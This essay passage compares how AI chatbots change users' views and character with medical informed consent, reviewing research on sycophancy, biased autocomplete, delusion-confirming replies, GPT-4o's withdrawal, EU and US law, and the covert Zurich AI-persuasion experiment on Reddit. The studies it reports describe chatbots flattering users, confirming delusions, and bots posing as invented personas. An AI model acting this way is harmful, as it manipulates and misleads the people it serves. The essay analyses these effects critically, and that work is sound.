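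A follow-up led by researchers at Cornell University appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants answered survey questions on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Some saw biased autocomplete suggestions as they wrote. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that the attitudes of those who saw the suggestions moved towards the AI's position, even among people who used none of the suggested text. Most did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed.

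The researchers also tested whether warnings would help by telling some people beforehand that the AI would be biased, and others afterwards that it had been. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that disclosure will protect users, but medical warnings don't usually prevent side effects either. A leaflet that lists nausea helps the patient decide whether to take the drug, and recognise the cause if she feels sick. A warning about a biased assistant could still help users decide whether to use it, if they are free to turn it off. It seems much less able to help them recognise the assistant's influence, because people who don't notice that their opinion has changed have no symptom to connect with the warning.

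### Chatbots that take the user's side

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases.

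In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds of messages. On a seven-point scale, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot afterwards rated themselves about one point more in the right than those whose chatbot did not flatter them. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues published this experiment in *Science* in 2026 as one of three, which involved 2,405 people in all.

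These experiments measured beliefs and intentions immediately after one conversation. They don't show whether people who felt they were in the right later lost friends.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Every other day, Americans in the trial discussed topics such as relationships and careers with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. Another group had no chatbot. The trial measured people's attitudes to relationships and where they preferred to seek advice.

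By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as before, but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions than people with the neutral chatbot were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A statistical analysis suggested that this was partly because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did. If so, a chatbot could make someone less satisfied with their marriage even if the marriage itself hadn't changed.

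The drop in satisfaction is small, and it comes from comparing two kinds of chatbot, so it shows the effect of sycophancy rather than of using AI. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people less intellectually humble than the neutral one, and in a separate experiment with 1,099 people it did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict. These findings seem to conflict with Cheng's results, perhaps because the chatbots used for comparison differed. In one of Cheng's experiments, the non-flattering reply agreed with most people that the user was wrong, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people humbler.

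Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity. They chose after short conversations, without having gone through the three weeks, much like a patient choosing a drug by how she felt in the first hour.

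### Approval at the time and regret later

Experiments can show what effects a chatbot has on people, but not how often those effects occur in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* examines that question using about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude to classify the conversations, so they did not have to read private messages. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

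Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The man with the divorce letters is therefore in the riskier group.

The researchers also looked for signs that users had actually changed, beyond the potential for change. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as that the authorities were watching them. Users acted on such beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. In 0.018%, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. Several regretted it immediately. One said "it wasn't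 me", and another said "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and for those in which users had apparently taken on false beliefs. It was below average only when conversations showed signs of actual harm that users could see for themselves, such as regret about a message.

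Someone who sends a cruel message and gets blocked soon learns that it was a mistake, but someone persuaded that his colleagues are spying on him keeps noticing things that seem to confirm it. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. A company that counted complaints would therefore learn about the bad messages but miss many of the delusions.

The study did not follow the people who gave a thumbs-up to see how many later regretted it. It also missed anyone who regretted a conversation but never came back to tell the chatbot, so its rates are probably too low. A classifier's judgement that someone's beliefs have changed is also weaker evidence than asking that person what they believe before and after.

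### When a model disappears

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people were protesting online. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts made on X over nine days. About 27% expressed some kind of attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user, apparently using their own name for the model, wrote, "I lost Solace today." A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning".

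OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the company announced in early 2026 that it would also withdraw the model from its API for software developers. The paper reports that users called the model's successors "cold" and "soulless". The argument continued that summer. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorts about 57,000 posts by theme, lists companionship, practical help and the loss of a relationship among the experiences people described.

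These reports of abrupt loss recall the patient who had to have a brain stimulator removed and missed "the old me". They don't measure how attached people were or how long they grieved. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest slogan, and campaigners have reasons to express themselves strongly. Many of them also objected to having had no choice, and OpenAI would presumably have faced some of the same anger if it had withdrawn an ordinary software product. Still, Kirk's trial found a milder version of the same sadness among ordinary adults after only four weeks, so the posts are unlikely to be only a performance.

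The protest also shows that chatbot users risk losing a relationship at a time the company chooses, which terms of service rarely make vivid. A patient on an SSRI can taper off over months, but GPT-4o's users had no time to do the same.

### Setting the effects beside the medical ones

The biggest gap in this research is the lack of data on character. None of these trials reported whether users became more neurotic, more open or less kind, as studies of antidepressants and psilocybin have. The nearest evidence comes from interviews in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), where most participants who used AI to handle difficult conversations said it had made them calmer, more confident or more understanding of others. A few had begun to doubt themselves or worried about losing their personality. They may be right, but interviews cannot show whether their personalities had changed.

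The AI trials assigned chatbots at random, which makes them better in one respect than much of the medical research. Many of the DBS and psilocybin studies had no comparison group, so their figures include changes that would have happened anyway. But the chatbot trials lasted weeks at most, while some medical researchers followed patients for a year or longer. The effect sizes below use different scales and comparisons, so they can't be ranked.

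| Source of change | Speed | Size | How long it lasted | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Seconds to hours for tremor; weeks or months for mood | 27 of 49 patients changed meaningfully on a trait they valued, mostly for the better | Ratings followed for one year | New settings stop some changes; damage to a marriage or career may remain |
| SSRI | Usually two to six weeks | Neuroticism down 0.38 on a five-point scale at six weeks | Reduction still present six months later in one trial | Most effects fade after tapering; some sexual problems persist |
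| Psilocybin with therapy | Hours to days | Neuroticism down 0.63 on the same scale at six weeks | Higher openness about 16 months later in some volunteers | Nothing to switch off after the session |
| Warm chatbot, four weeks | Higher liking at first session; attachment grew over weeks | Wish for AI companionship 5.8 points out of 100 higher than with a cold chatbot | Not measured after use ended | Not measured |
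| Sycophantic chatbot, one conversation | Minutes | Users felt about one point out of seven more in the right than with a non-sycophantic chatbot | Not measured after the session | Not measured |
| Sycophantic chatbot, three weeks | Shift in advice-seeking appeared early | Social satisfaction 0.19 points out of seven lower than with a neutral chatbot | Not measured after use ended | Not measured |
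| Biased writing assistant | One writing task | Attitudes moved towards the assistant's side | Measured after writing; no long-term figure | Telling people afterwards did not undo the shift |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o | Hours | Not measured; users reported grief and anger | Not measured | OpenAI restored access for paying users; effect on their distress not measured |
| Any AI system, effect on broad personality traits | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

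## Where does the comparison with medicine fail?

Better measurements of how chatbots affect people would help a company write an honest warning, but they would not show that prior consent, a practice designed for doctors and patients, also suits companies and their users. Some differences between the two relationships make consent harder to rely on for AI, and one makes it less necessary.

### No illness to recover from

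Doctors justify the risk of a treatment by pointing to the illness. Adrian put up with a lot of change to be rid of most of his compulsions, and many patients regard such change as recovery. The man with the divorce letters was not ill and had no healthier earlier self for a chatbot to restore, so if he now cares less about his daughter's opinion, that change can't be called a recovery.

The absence of illness is a poor reason not to ask AI users for consent. Doctors also treat healthy people, such as those who want contraceptives or cosmetic surgery, and they don't relax consent requirements for them. If anything, they should take more care over consent, since a healthy patient has less to gain from the risk. Some AI users are also depressed or lonely, which puts them much closer to patients.

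Doctors and patients also rely on a diagnosis to decide which changes count as improvements. If someone with OCD stops washing his hands forty times a day, they don't need a theory of the good life to call that an improvement. A healthy person has no diagnosis, and the nearest substitute is how he would have developed without the AI system. Kanwal and Tran concede that this baseline is inadequate when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, violence or discrimination, because leaving him alone may not benefit him. Somebody then has to judge which changes are for the better. A regulator can sensibly write that the benefits of an antidepressant outweigh its risks, but it is hard to know what this would mean for a change in someone's politics.

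With AI, the change in the user may also be unrelated to the benefit. A patient on paroxetine may be unable to get relief without the change of personality. But the man wanted letters, and a duller chatbot that never discussed his daughter could have written them just as well. The company that made his chatbot therefore has less excuse than a drug manufacturer for treating the change as a necessary part of the service.

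### Duties and profits

A neurologist has a duty to act in his patient's interests. If he neglects it, he can lose his licence and the patient can sue him. A chatbot company usually owes its users much less, and it may earn more if they change in certain ways, such as coming to want its product every evening.

Doctors have conflicts of interest too. Many surgeons earn more when they operate, and drug companies pay for much of the research on their own drugs. Informed consent became important partly because doctors' good intentions had not protected patients. AI companies do face some legal penalties. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. If companies profit from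 changing people, that seems a reason to ask for consent more often.

A patient's consent is only one of several protections. Before a neurologist asks a patient to sign a consent form, a regulator has examined the device and a hospital has checked the neurologist's qualifications. Both checks protect the patient even if he misunderstands the form, whereas the man who used the AI had little protection besides the terms of service.

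In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) worried about consent being available without medicine's other protections. The draft Act they were commenting on exempted systems for approved therapeutic purposes from its ban on subliminal techniques, provided the user had given specific informed consent. They thought this reasonable for psychiatry, where persuasion may be essential to the treatment, but feared that a company could claim the exemption by writing a therapeutic purpose into its terms of service.

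At the time, regulators were badly placed to stop this. The EU had no common procedure for approving digital therapeutics (software intended to treat a medical condition), and only Belgium and Germany had national schemes for assessing them. Most digital health apps had been developed without medical professionals. Franklin and colleagues therefore wanted a licensing system for therapeutic AI. An app that helps people with their mental health can also collect data on their psychological weaknesses, much as some medicines can also be used as recreational drugs.

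People can validly agree to take advice from someone who profits from it, as when they ask a salesman which mattress to buy, but their agreement gives them no reason to think the advice is good. A medical patient can usually assume some loyalty from the person advising her, but an AI user can't, even if he signs the same consent form.

### A treatment that keeps changing

Exposure to a chatbot is less standardized than a medical treatment. A psilocybin patient takes a known dose on a known day, and someone prescribed 20 mg of fluoxetine gets the same molecule as the people in the trials. Two people who open the same chatbot may have conversations with almost nothing in common, because one wants help with a spreadsheet and the other wants advice on whether to leave his wife. The company can also replace the model overnight, as happened to GPT-4o's users.

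Suppose a company updates its chatbot every three months, and a decent trial takes six months to run and analyse. By the time the results come out, users are talking to a version two updates newer than the one tested. A consent form based on those results would describe a version that is no longer available.

This is less of a problem for features that stay the same. Kirk's trial measured the effect of warmth even though every participant had different conversations. A company could warn people about warmth or flattery and keep the same warning as long as updates didn't change those features. Deep brain stimulation is also continuous and personalized, and doctors can easily describe its main risks.

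A drug company, however, cannot alter its molecule without going back to the regulator. Franklin and colleagues argued that the European Medicines Agency would have to adapt its procedures for changes to approved medicines to handle updates to AI software. They also expected evidence on AI therapies to shift from randomised trials towards data from ordinary use, because the systems adapt to their surroundings. Such data are more up to date but, like the DBS studies without control groups, make it harder to tell whether the software caused a change. A user's consent therefore covers what somebody could have told them at the time, and it covers a little less after each substantial update.

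Kanwal and Tran propose a limit that would carry over from one version to the next. At each time t, they measure the gap Δ(t) between the preferences a person would be expected to have with the AI system and those they would be expected to have under the baseline. They then require

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B  and  Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B is a total budget for influence and δ a ceiling. The budget takes account of how long a change lasts. A gap of two units that persists for ten days uses up 20 units, as does a gap of one unit that persists for twenty days. Kanwal and Tran describe the ceiling as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how large the gap may be at any moment, so a slow drift and a sudden jump hit it at the same point.

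The formula also compares expected preferences, which are averages, so a system equally likely to make someone more or less devout could count as having no influence on his religion. Nobody yet knows how to measure the units, which Kanwal and Tran leave to future research. A working version would help limit harm from a product that keeps changing, but someone other than the person being protected would still choose the limit.

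### Words that give reasons

An electrode affects a patient by passing current through brain tissue, whereas a chatbot can influence someone by giving him reasons he can assess. It might tell the man that his pension would support him from the age of 62. If he checks the arithmetic, finds it right and decides to retire, the chatbot has done what a well-informed friend would have done, and it would be absurd to require him to sign a consent form first.

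The contrast between words and electric current is the best argument against copying medical consent, and it holds for a great many exchanges. But it is only a rough guide to what matters, which is whether a person can assess the thing that is changing her mind. Psychotherapists also work mostly with words, and they ask for consent. Words can affect people in ways unrelated to reasons, as they did in the trials of biased autocomplete and warm chatbots. Conversely, a drug can lead someone to a good reason, as when a woman at a retreat realised how much she had resented her mother.

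The European Commission draws a similar line between persuasion and manipulation. Someone who persuades is open about their aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it, whereas manipulation is usually covert, often exploits psychological weaknesses and often benefits the manipulator. For example, a company that analyses its customers' emotions with their knowledge, to support them better, is using persuasion. It would be manipulating them if it secretly analysed their emotions to offer expensive products when they were most likely to buy.

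Neither openness nor accuracy is quite enough, though. Franklin and colleagues mention guilt trips, which can work even on someone who knows what is going on. The EU's highest court has held that accurate information can mislead consumers if a trader presents it in a way that distorts their decision.

Under Kanwal and Tran's own rule about reasons, which they call epistemic integrity, a system should not be expected to increase the factual errors on which someone's preferences depend. In earlier research, they found that inaccurate folk theories could shape students' preferences about education, and that correcting the errors changed what the students wanted. Nobody would think the correction required the students' written consent. However, the rule doesn't cover moral disagreement, and a chatbot could follow it and still influence someone's preferences by choosing which true things to mention.

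One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether a new opinion would hold up once the person learned where it came from. If the man finds out that his chatbot was designed to keep him talking, he can recheck the pension figures, and they will still add up. If he has come to believe that he was in the right throughout his divorce, and then learns that the chatbot agrees with almost everyone, he has much less to check. The argument from reasons therefore justifies the influence of the pension calculation but not that of eight months of flattery, even though both came in sentences.

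### When the system also does the asking

An electrode cannot influence the patient's decision to have it implanted. Once it is running, it may affect her later decisions, but a doctor still asks for her consent. A chatbot can ask for permission itself, at a moment when the user is tired or grateful, and answer his doubts in whatever way has worked on him before. Even without intending to manipulate anyone, a company could also test a hundred versions of the request and keep the one that most people accepted.

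Doctors influence consent as well. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people liked a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. More patients will probably consent if a surgeon tells them that 90% survive than if the surgeon tells them that 10% die. The usual remedy is to give both figures, and nobody concludes from this that patients can't consent to surgery.

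A chatbot can ask millions of people for consent and learn from every refusal, which a surgeon cannot do. It can also learn much more about a user in eight months than a surgeon usually knows about a patient. An answer obtained by the system that benefits from it is therefore weaker evidence of what the user wants than an answer given to a doctor.

### Is there a prior self to ask?

Kanwal and Tran's theory raises a deeper problem, which would remain even if the person asking were completely neutral. They call their approach Constructive Alignment because they think people construct their preferences through interaction with other people, tools and institutions. They also think preferences come in layers, from passing wants to practical goals, a sense of identity and lasting values, and that all of these layers can change.

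Asking about preferences is one of the interactions that construct them. People express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and the order of questions in a survey affects the answers. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. Their model expresses this as

(x, θ, b) at t+1 ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at t)

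where x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b their beliefs, a the system's action and m the way the interaction is set up, including how options are presented. The formula means that all of these together determine how likely each next state is. A consent form belongs to m. Someone who reads it may finish with preferences that she did not have when she started, so the form cannot simply record what she wanted all along.

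This objection is not serious, because consent is an act rather than a report of an existing preference. Someone who had never thought of marrying her friend until he proposed can still accept him, and her answer counts even though his question gave her the idea. Similarly, a patient may first discover how much she values patience when the neurologist asks what she would hate to lose, but her answer is still a decision made by the person entitled to make it.

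The theory is more damaging to prior endorsement. Users' answers to a company's own questionnaire would be poor evidence if the company wanted to claim that they had always hoped to become more decisive.

Kanwal and Tran's sources don't suggest that people make up all their preferences on the spot. Making a choice changes later preferences mostly when the original ones were weak or uncertain, and values are relatively persistent. A person may have no settled view on how warm a chatbot should be but a very firm one on whether to risk losing interest in his children. People are therefore better able to decide in advance about the changes that matter most, at least when someone can describe those changes in familiar terms.

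A company can also measure how wording affects consent. Suppose it randomly gives people one of two honest descriptions of the same risk, and 80% agree after reading the first but only 50% after reading the second. At least 30% of people would have answered differently with the other version, and their consent deserves less weight. If the figures were 80% and 78%, the company could be more confident in the consent it received, although the wording could still have swayed similar numbers of people in opposite directions.

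None of Kanwal and Tran's constraints requires prior consent. They call for later approval, limited influence and epistemic integrity. They also want a system to avoid setting people's wants against their deeper values, and to keep people's options open when it is uncertain what they want. A system could do all this without ever warning the man that he might change. But their theory doesn't justify failing to ask for his consent. If every interaction shapes preferences, a chatbot that starts without asking shapes them too, and its user gets no chance to refuse.

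Their model separates the system's actions, which the system learns to choose, from the design of the interaction, which companies and public institutions can control. This suggests that a company or public institution, rather than the chatbot, should write the consent request. They can settle the wording of that request even though nobody can approve every sentence a chatbot will produce.

### What one person cannot authorise for others

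The woman with Parkinson's disease can accept the risk of becoming impatient, but her husband will have to live with any impatience too. So medicine already has side effects on people who didn't consent to them, sometimes far beyond the patient's family. For example, a patient who agrees to take an antibiotic does not authorise the spread of resistant bacteria, which public health authorities have to deal with separately.

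AI systems can affect outsiders on a much larger scale than medical treatments can. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another randomised study, people who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 US elections consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies show that software can influence large groups without arguing with anyone, but they examined social media, so they don't show how chatbots affect public opinion.

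In research on creative work, access to generative AI improved individual performance but made the work less varied as a whole. Even if every writer gave fully informed consent to using it, readers would still get more similar stories.

Suppose ten million voters use a chatbot that changes the vote of one user in a hundred, always in the same direction. Many users would reasonably accept a 1% chance of being influenced in return for a useful product. But the chatbot would switch 100,000 votes in total, which could decide a close referendum. People who had never used it would also have to live under the result, and the users' consent would not count as theirs, however many users gave it.

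Newspapers, churches and schools also change public opinion without everyone's consent. Democracies can tolerate this partly because these institutions compete and disagree, and because anyone can read what a newspaper prints. A slant in a popular chatbot could reach millions of people through private conversations that outsiders can't see.

Franklin and colleagues propose strong privacy rules and informed consent to protect individuals, and transparency, audits and measures against bias to protect groups. That division seems right, because even a perfect consent process would do nothing about the 100,000 votes.

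### European law as a test

The AI Act gives some idea of how far lawmakers have been willing to extend medical consent. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI practice only if it meets four conditions at once:

1. Someone puts the system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
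4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed some of its rules on high-risk systems, the last of them to August 2028, but the ban stayed in force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for breaking the ban as high. Regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2025, but a later overview by the Forum reported that nobody had announced any enforcement action about a year after the ban took effect.

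According to *Recital 29* of the Act, the ban is not meant to reach lawful medical care, and the examples given are physical rehabilitation and psychological help for people with a mental illness. Such care must follow the applicable law and medical standards, which include, for example, the explicit consent of patients or their legal representatives. The draft that Franklin and colleagues criticised put a therapeutic exemption in the article itself. The final Act deals with treatment in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create a separate rule.

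Even in medicine, consent is not enough by itself. A company with a user's signed consent would still have to meet the standards that apply to treatment before it began subliminal treatment for depression.

Consent plays a less consistent role in the Commission's guidelines outside medicine. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The guidelines' examples are still the best indication of how the Commission reads the law. The table compares them with the EU's newer ban on AI-generated intimate images.

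| Example | Does a ban apply? | Part played by consent |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques in psychological treatment | No, if the treatment follows the law and medical standards | Explicit consent is a condition |
| Subliminal techniques for learning a language | No, if the system is open about them | The learner's free and informed consent is part of the reason |
| Chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | No, because significant harm is unlikely | None mentioned |
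| Companion chatbot with human-like features that make users more engaged | No, unless other manipulation makes serious harm or unhealthy dependence likely | None mentioned |
| Well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and leads them into dangerous exercise | Yes, even if the company did not intend it | None mentioned |
| Realistic AI-generated intimate image of an identifiable person | Yes, without that person's explicit consent | It decides the matter |

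The language learner comes closest to giving prior consent to AI influence. She can't notice each subliminal message when it appears, but she knows the course uses them and has agreed to their use, much as a patient agrees beforehand to an anaesthetic. So the Commission does not think only doctors can ask for this kind of permission.

The Commission's view of the smoking chatbot is harder to accept. It considers the chatbot's methods acceptable because the gain in health is worth a little discomfort. But a doctor who secretly treated a patient for smoking would wrong him even if the treatment worked. The ban on manipulation is mainly a rule against serious harm and does not protect a person's right to be asked for consent, though other EU laws on consumer protection or personal data might still apply to the chatbot.

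The ban also fits preference change badly. Franklin and colleagues objected in 2023 that the draft covered only behaviour, so a company could escape the rule by distorting what people wanted now if the harmful behaviour came much later. The Commission's guidelines have since narrowed this gap. They count interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as part of the distortion, and they don't require the harm to be immediate. Recital 29 also covers harm that builds up over time. But the distortion must still lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and to significant harm. The ban does not apply if the man's chatbot has quietly changed his politics without harming him.

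Article 5(1)(a) also contains no exception for users who agree. If a system manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, a company can't defend itself just by showing that they consented. Consent could help the company only as evidence that the influence was open and freely chosen, and therefore not manipulation. A click on the terms of service would rarely show that. The Commission expects people making an informed decision to understand how the system may affect their behaviour, which the man's terms didn't explain.

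In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, EU lawmakers made consent decisive by banning AI systems from producing realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not agreed. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and companies that offer systems for making such images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Consent can be decisive here because someone can describe the image before anyone makes it. The same requirement would be much harder to write into a rule about preference change, since no company could have told the man beforehand which of his opinions he would lose.

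## Which consent practices could be used for AI systems?

A company can tell a user what tends to happen to people who talk to its chatbot every evening, and ask whether he accepts that risk, even if it cannot predict which opinions he will lose. Lawmakers have seldom required companies to ask for such consent. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports that nearly 100 chatbot bills were introduced in US states that year. The companion-chatbot laws passed so far mostly require companies to identify their chatbots as machines, protect children and respond to users who talk about suicide.

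Gabriel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI assistants could influence "who we want to be and to become", and that people's relationships with them should preserve autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement. They thought the principles for assistants' behaviour should come from fair deliberation across society. That is a kind of shared decision, but it is remote from any individual user, who may still want a say in how they change.

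### Knowing that it is a machine

New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a company that offers an AI companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, once a day when they start talking and at least every three hours if they continue. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), New York lawmaker Alex Bores explains that people start to treat an AI as human even when they know what it is, and that the reminder is meant to interrupt their growing attachment. The reminder may help a little, but the people in Kirk's trial became attached to a chatbot even though they had signed up to talk to one.

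Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared 12 state laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* and found that all of them require disclosure that the chatbot is an AI. California's first such law requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). The man with the divorce letters knew from the first evening that he was using software, so these notices would have given him no new information. To consent to being changed, he would have needed to know how he might change and have a chance to refuse.

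Illinois has a much stricter standard for consent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires written agreement that is informed, specific and revocable. Accepting broad terms of use or closing a window doesn't count. But the Act requires this consent only when a licensed therapist records or transcribes sessions and uses AI for supporting tasks, such as preparing notes. This use is unlikely to change a client's character. Therapeutic conversations with AI might, but the Act forbids therapists from allowing them even if the client consents.

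| Rule | What it requires | Whose agreement it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion rule | Notice that the user is not talking to a human | Nobody's |
| California's SB 243 | Notice if people could mistake the chatbot for a human; a protocol for suicidal users | Nobody's |
| Illinois's therapy law | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy | The client's, for AI support in recorded or transcribed sessions |
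| China's companion rules | Notice, easy exit, no inducing of dependence | A guardian's for users under 14; the user's for training on sensitive chat data |
| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Risk assessments, time limits and other protections for children | A parent's, to relax the default limits |

### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes how a University of Zurich team secretly used AI bots to post more than a thousand comments there. The bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. According to iAfrica, the team's instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. According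 to a draft of the results, the bots' comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed.

The forum's members learned of the experiment from their moderators in April 2025. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers had apologised to the moderators for breaking the rule against AI comments, but thought the subject important enough to justify it. The university stood by its approval of the study and gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?*, a 2026 paper on the tactics of covert AI agents, cites a later report that the ethics committee was moving to stricter review.

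The forum's members had asked for someone to change their minds, but the forum's rules excluded AI comments. Members who changed their minds because they believed a survivor's testimony had not agreed to be persuaded by an invented survivor.

Other researchers have studied AI persuasion with consent. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned about the risks beforehand, and afterwards were told whether a human or an AI had been persuading them and which answers were correct. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a riskier experiment. Its participants knew they were talking to an AI and that what they read might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

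Participants can also give informed consent without being told whether their partner is a human or an AI, as everyone did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). By contrast, users of AI companions in New York are told that they are talking to an AI but are not asked for their consent.

The Zurich team could have asked forum members to join a study in which some of the replies over the next few months would come from AI. The team could fairly object that people argue differently when they know they are in a study, but this approach would have kept much of the realism. It might have drawn fewer and more trusting participants.

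### Telling users about measured effects

A drug leaflet lists measured effects. A similar notice for a companion chatbot might read, "After four weeks, people using our warm version scored about six points higher, out of 100, on wanting AI companionship than people using a cold version. We don't know what happens after a year."

Companies would need decent trials to write such notices. If a company wanted to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two versions, with the usual 80% chance of finding it if it exists, it would need about

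2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people

in each group. That makes roughly 3,100 in all, slightly fewer than Kirk's team recruited for their two trials. A company with a hundred million users could easily afford this, though it would dislike waiting for the results before releasing an update.

California will soon require something similar for children. Adam's Law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), makes companies assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Companies must justify relying only on public benchmarks. But the harms they must assess are physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination, which might not include a girl gradually losing interest in her friends.

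A company could make its notice misleading by testing a milder version than the one it sells, stopping the trial after a week, or publishing an average that hides the few people who changed a great deal. Outside testers could prevent much of this by deciding beforehand what to measure and how long the trial will run. They would also have to study people using the chatbot. Gabriel and colleagues complained that evaluators mostly examine the model on its own.

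### Naming what one would hate to lose

Parkinson's patients in Cleveland named three personal characteristics before deep brain stimulation and rated them again afterwards. A chatbot user could do the same in five minutes, on a page outside the chat. An open question would be best, such as what her closest friend would miss about her if she changed, because a company that offered a list could fill it with traits its product never affects.

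Existing persona settings let users choose what a companion is like, and sometimes build one from scratch, but they don't let users say which of their own traits they want to keep.

The list would also help a manipulator choose which traits to target. If a user prizes her patience, a chatbot with access to the list can praise her for it until she rates herself more patient, even if her children would disagree. The company should therefore keep the list out of the chatbot's memory and training data.

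Three characteristics cannot cover everything, but a suggestion from Ashton and Franklin could fill some of the gap. They propose that a recommender system show people the tastes it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether it is right. If it is wrong, the system would treat the viewing as an anomaly instead of a new taste. A chatbot company could likewise show the man its system's guess that he now wants to retire. He might be surprised at how far he had moved, or explain that he had only been complaining about his boss. Since seeing the guess could give him the idea, the company should ask him what he wants before showing it.

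### Asking someone who knows the user

Relatives sometimes noticed impulsiveness that DBS patients had missed. A chatbot user could nominate someone to rate the same characteristics every few months, without letting them read the conversations.

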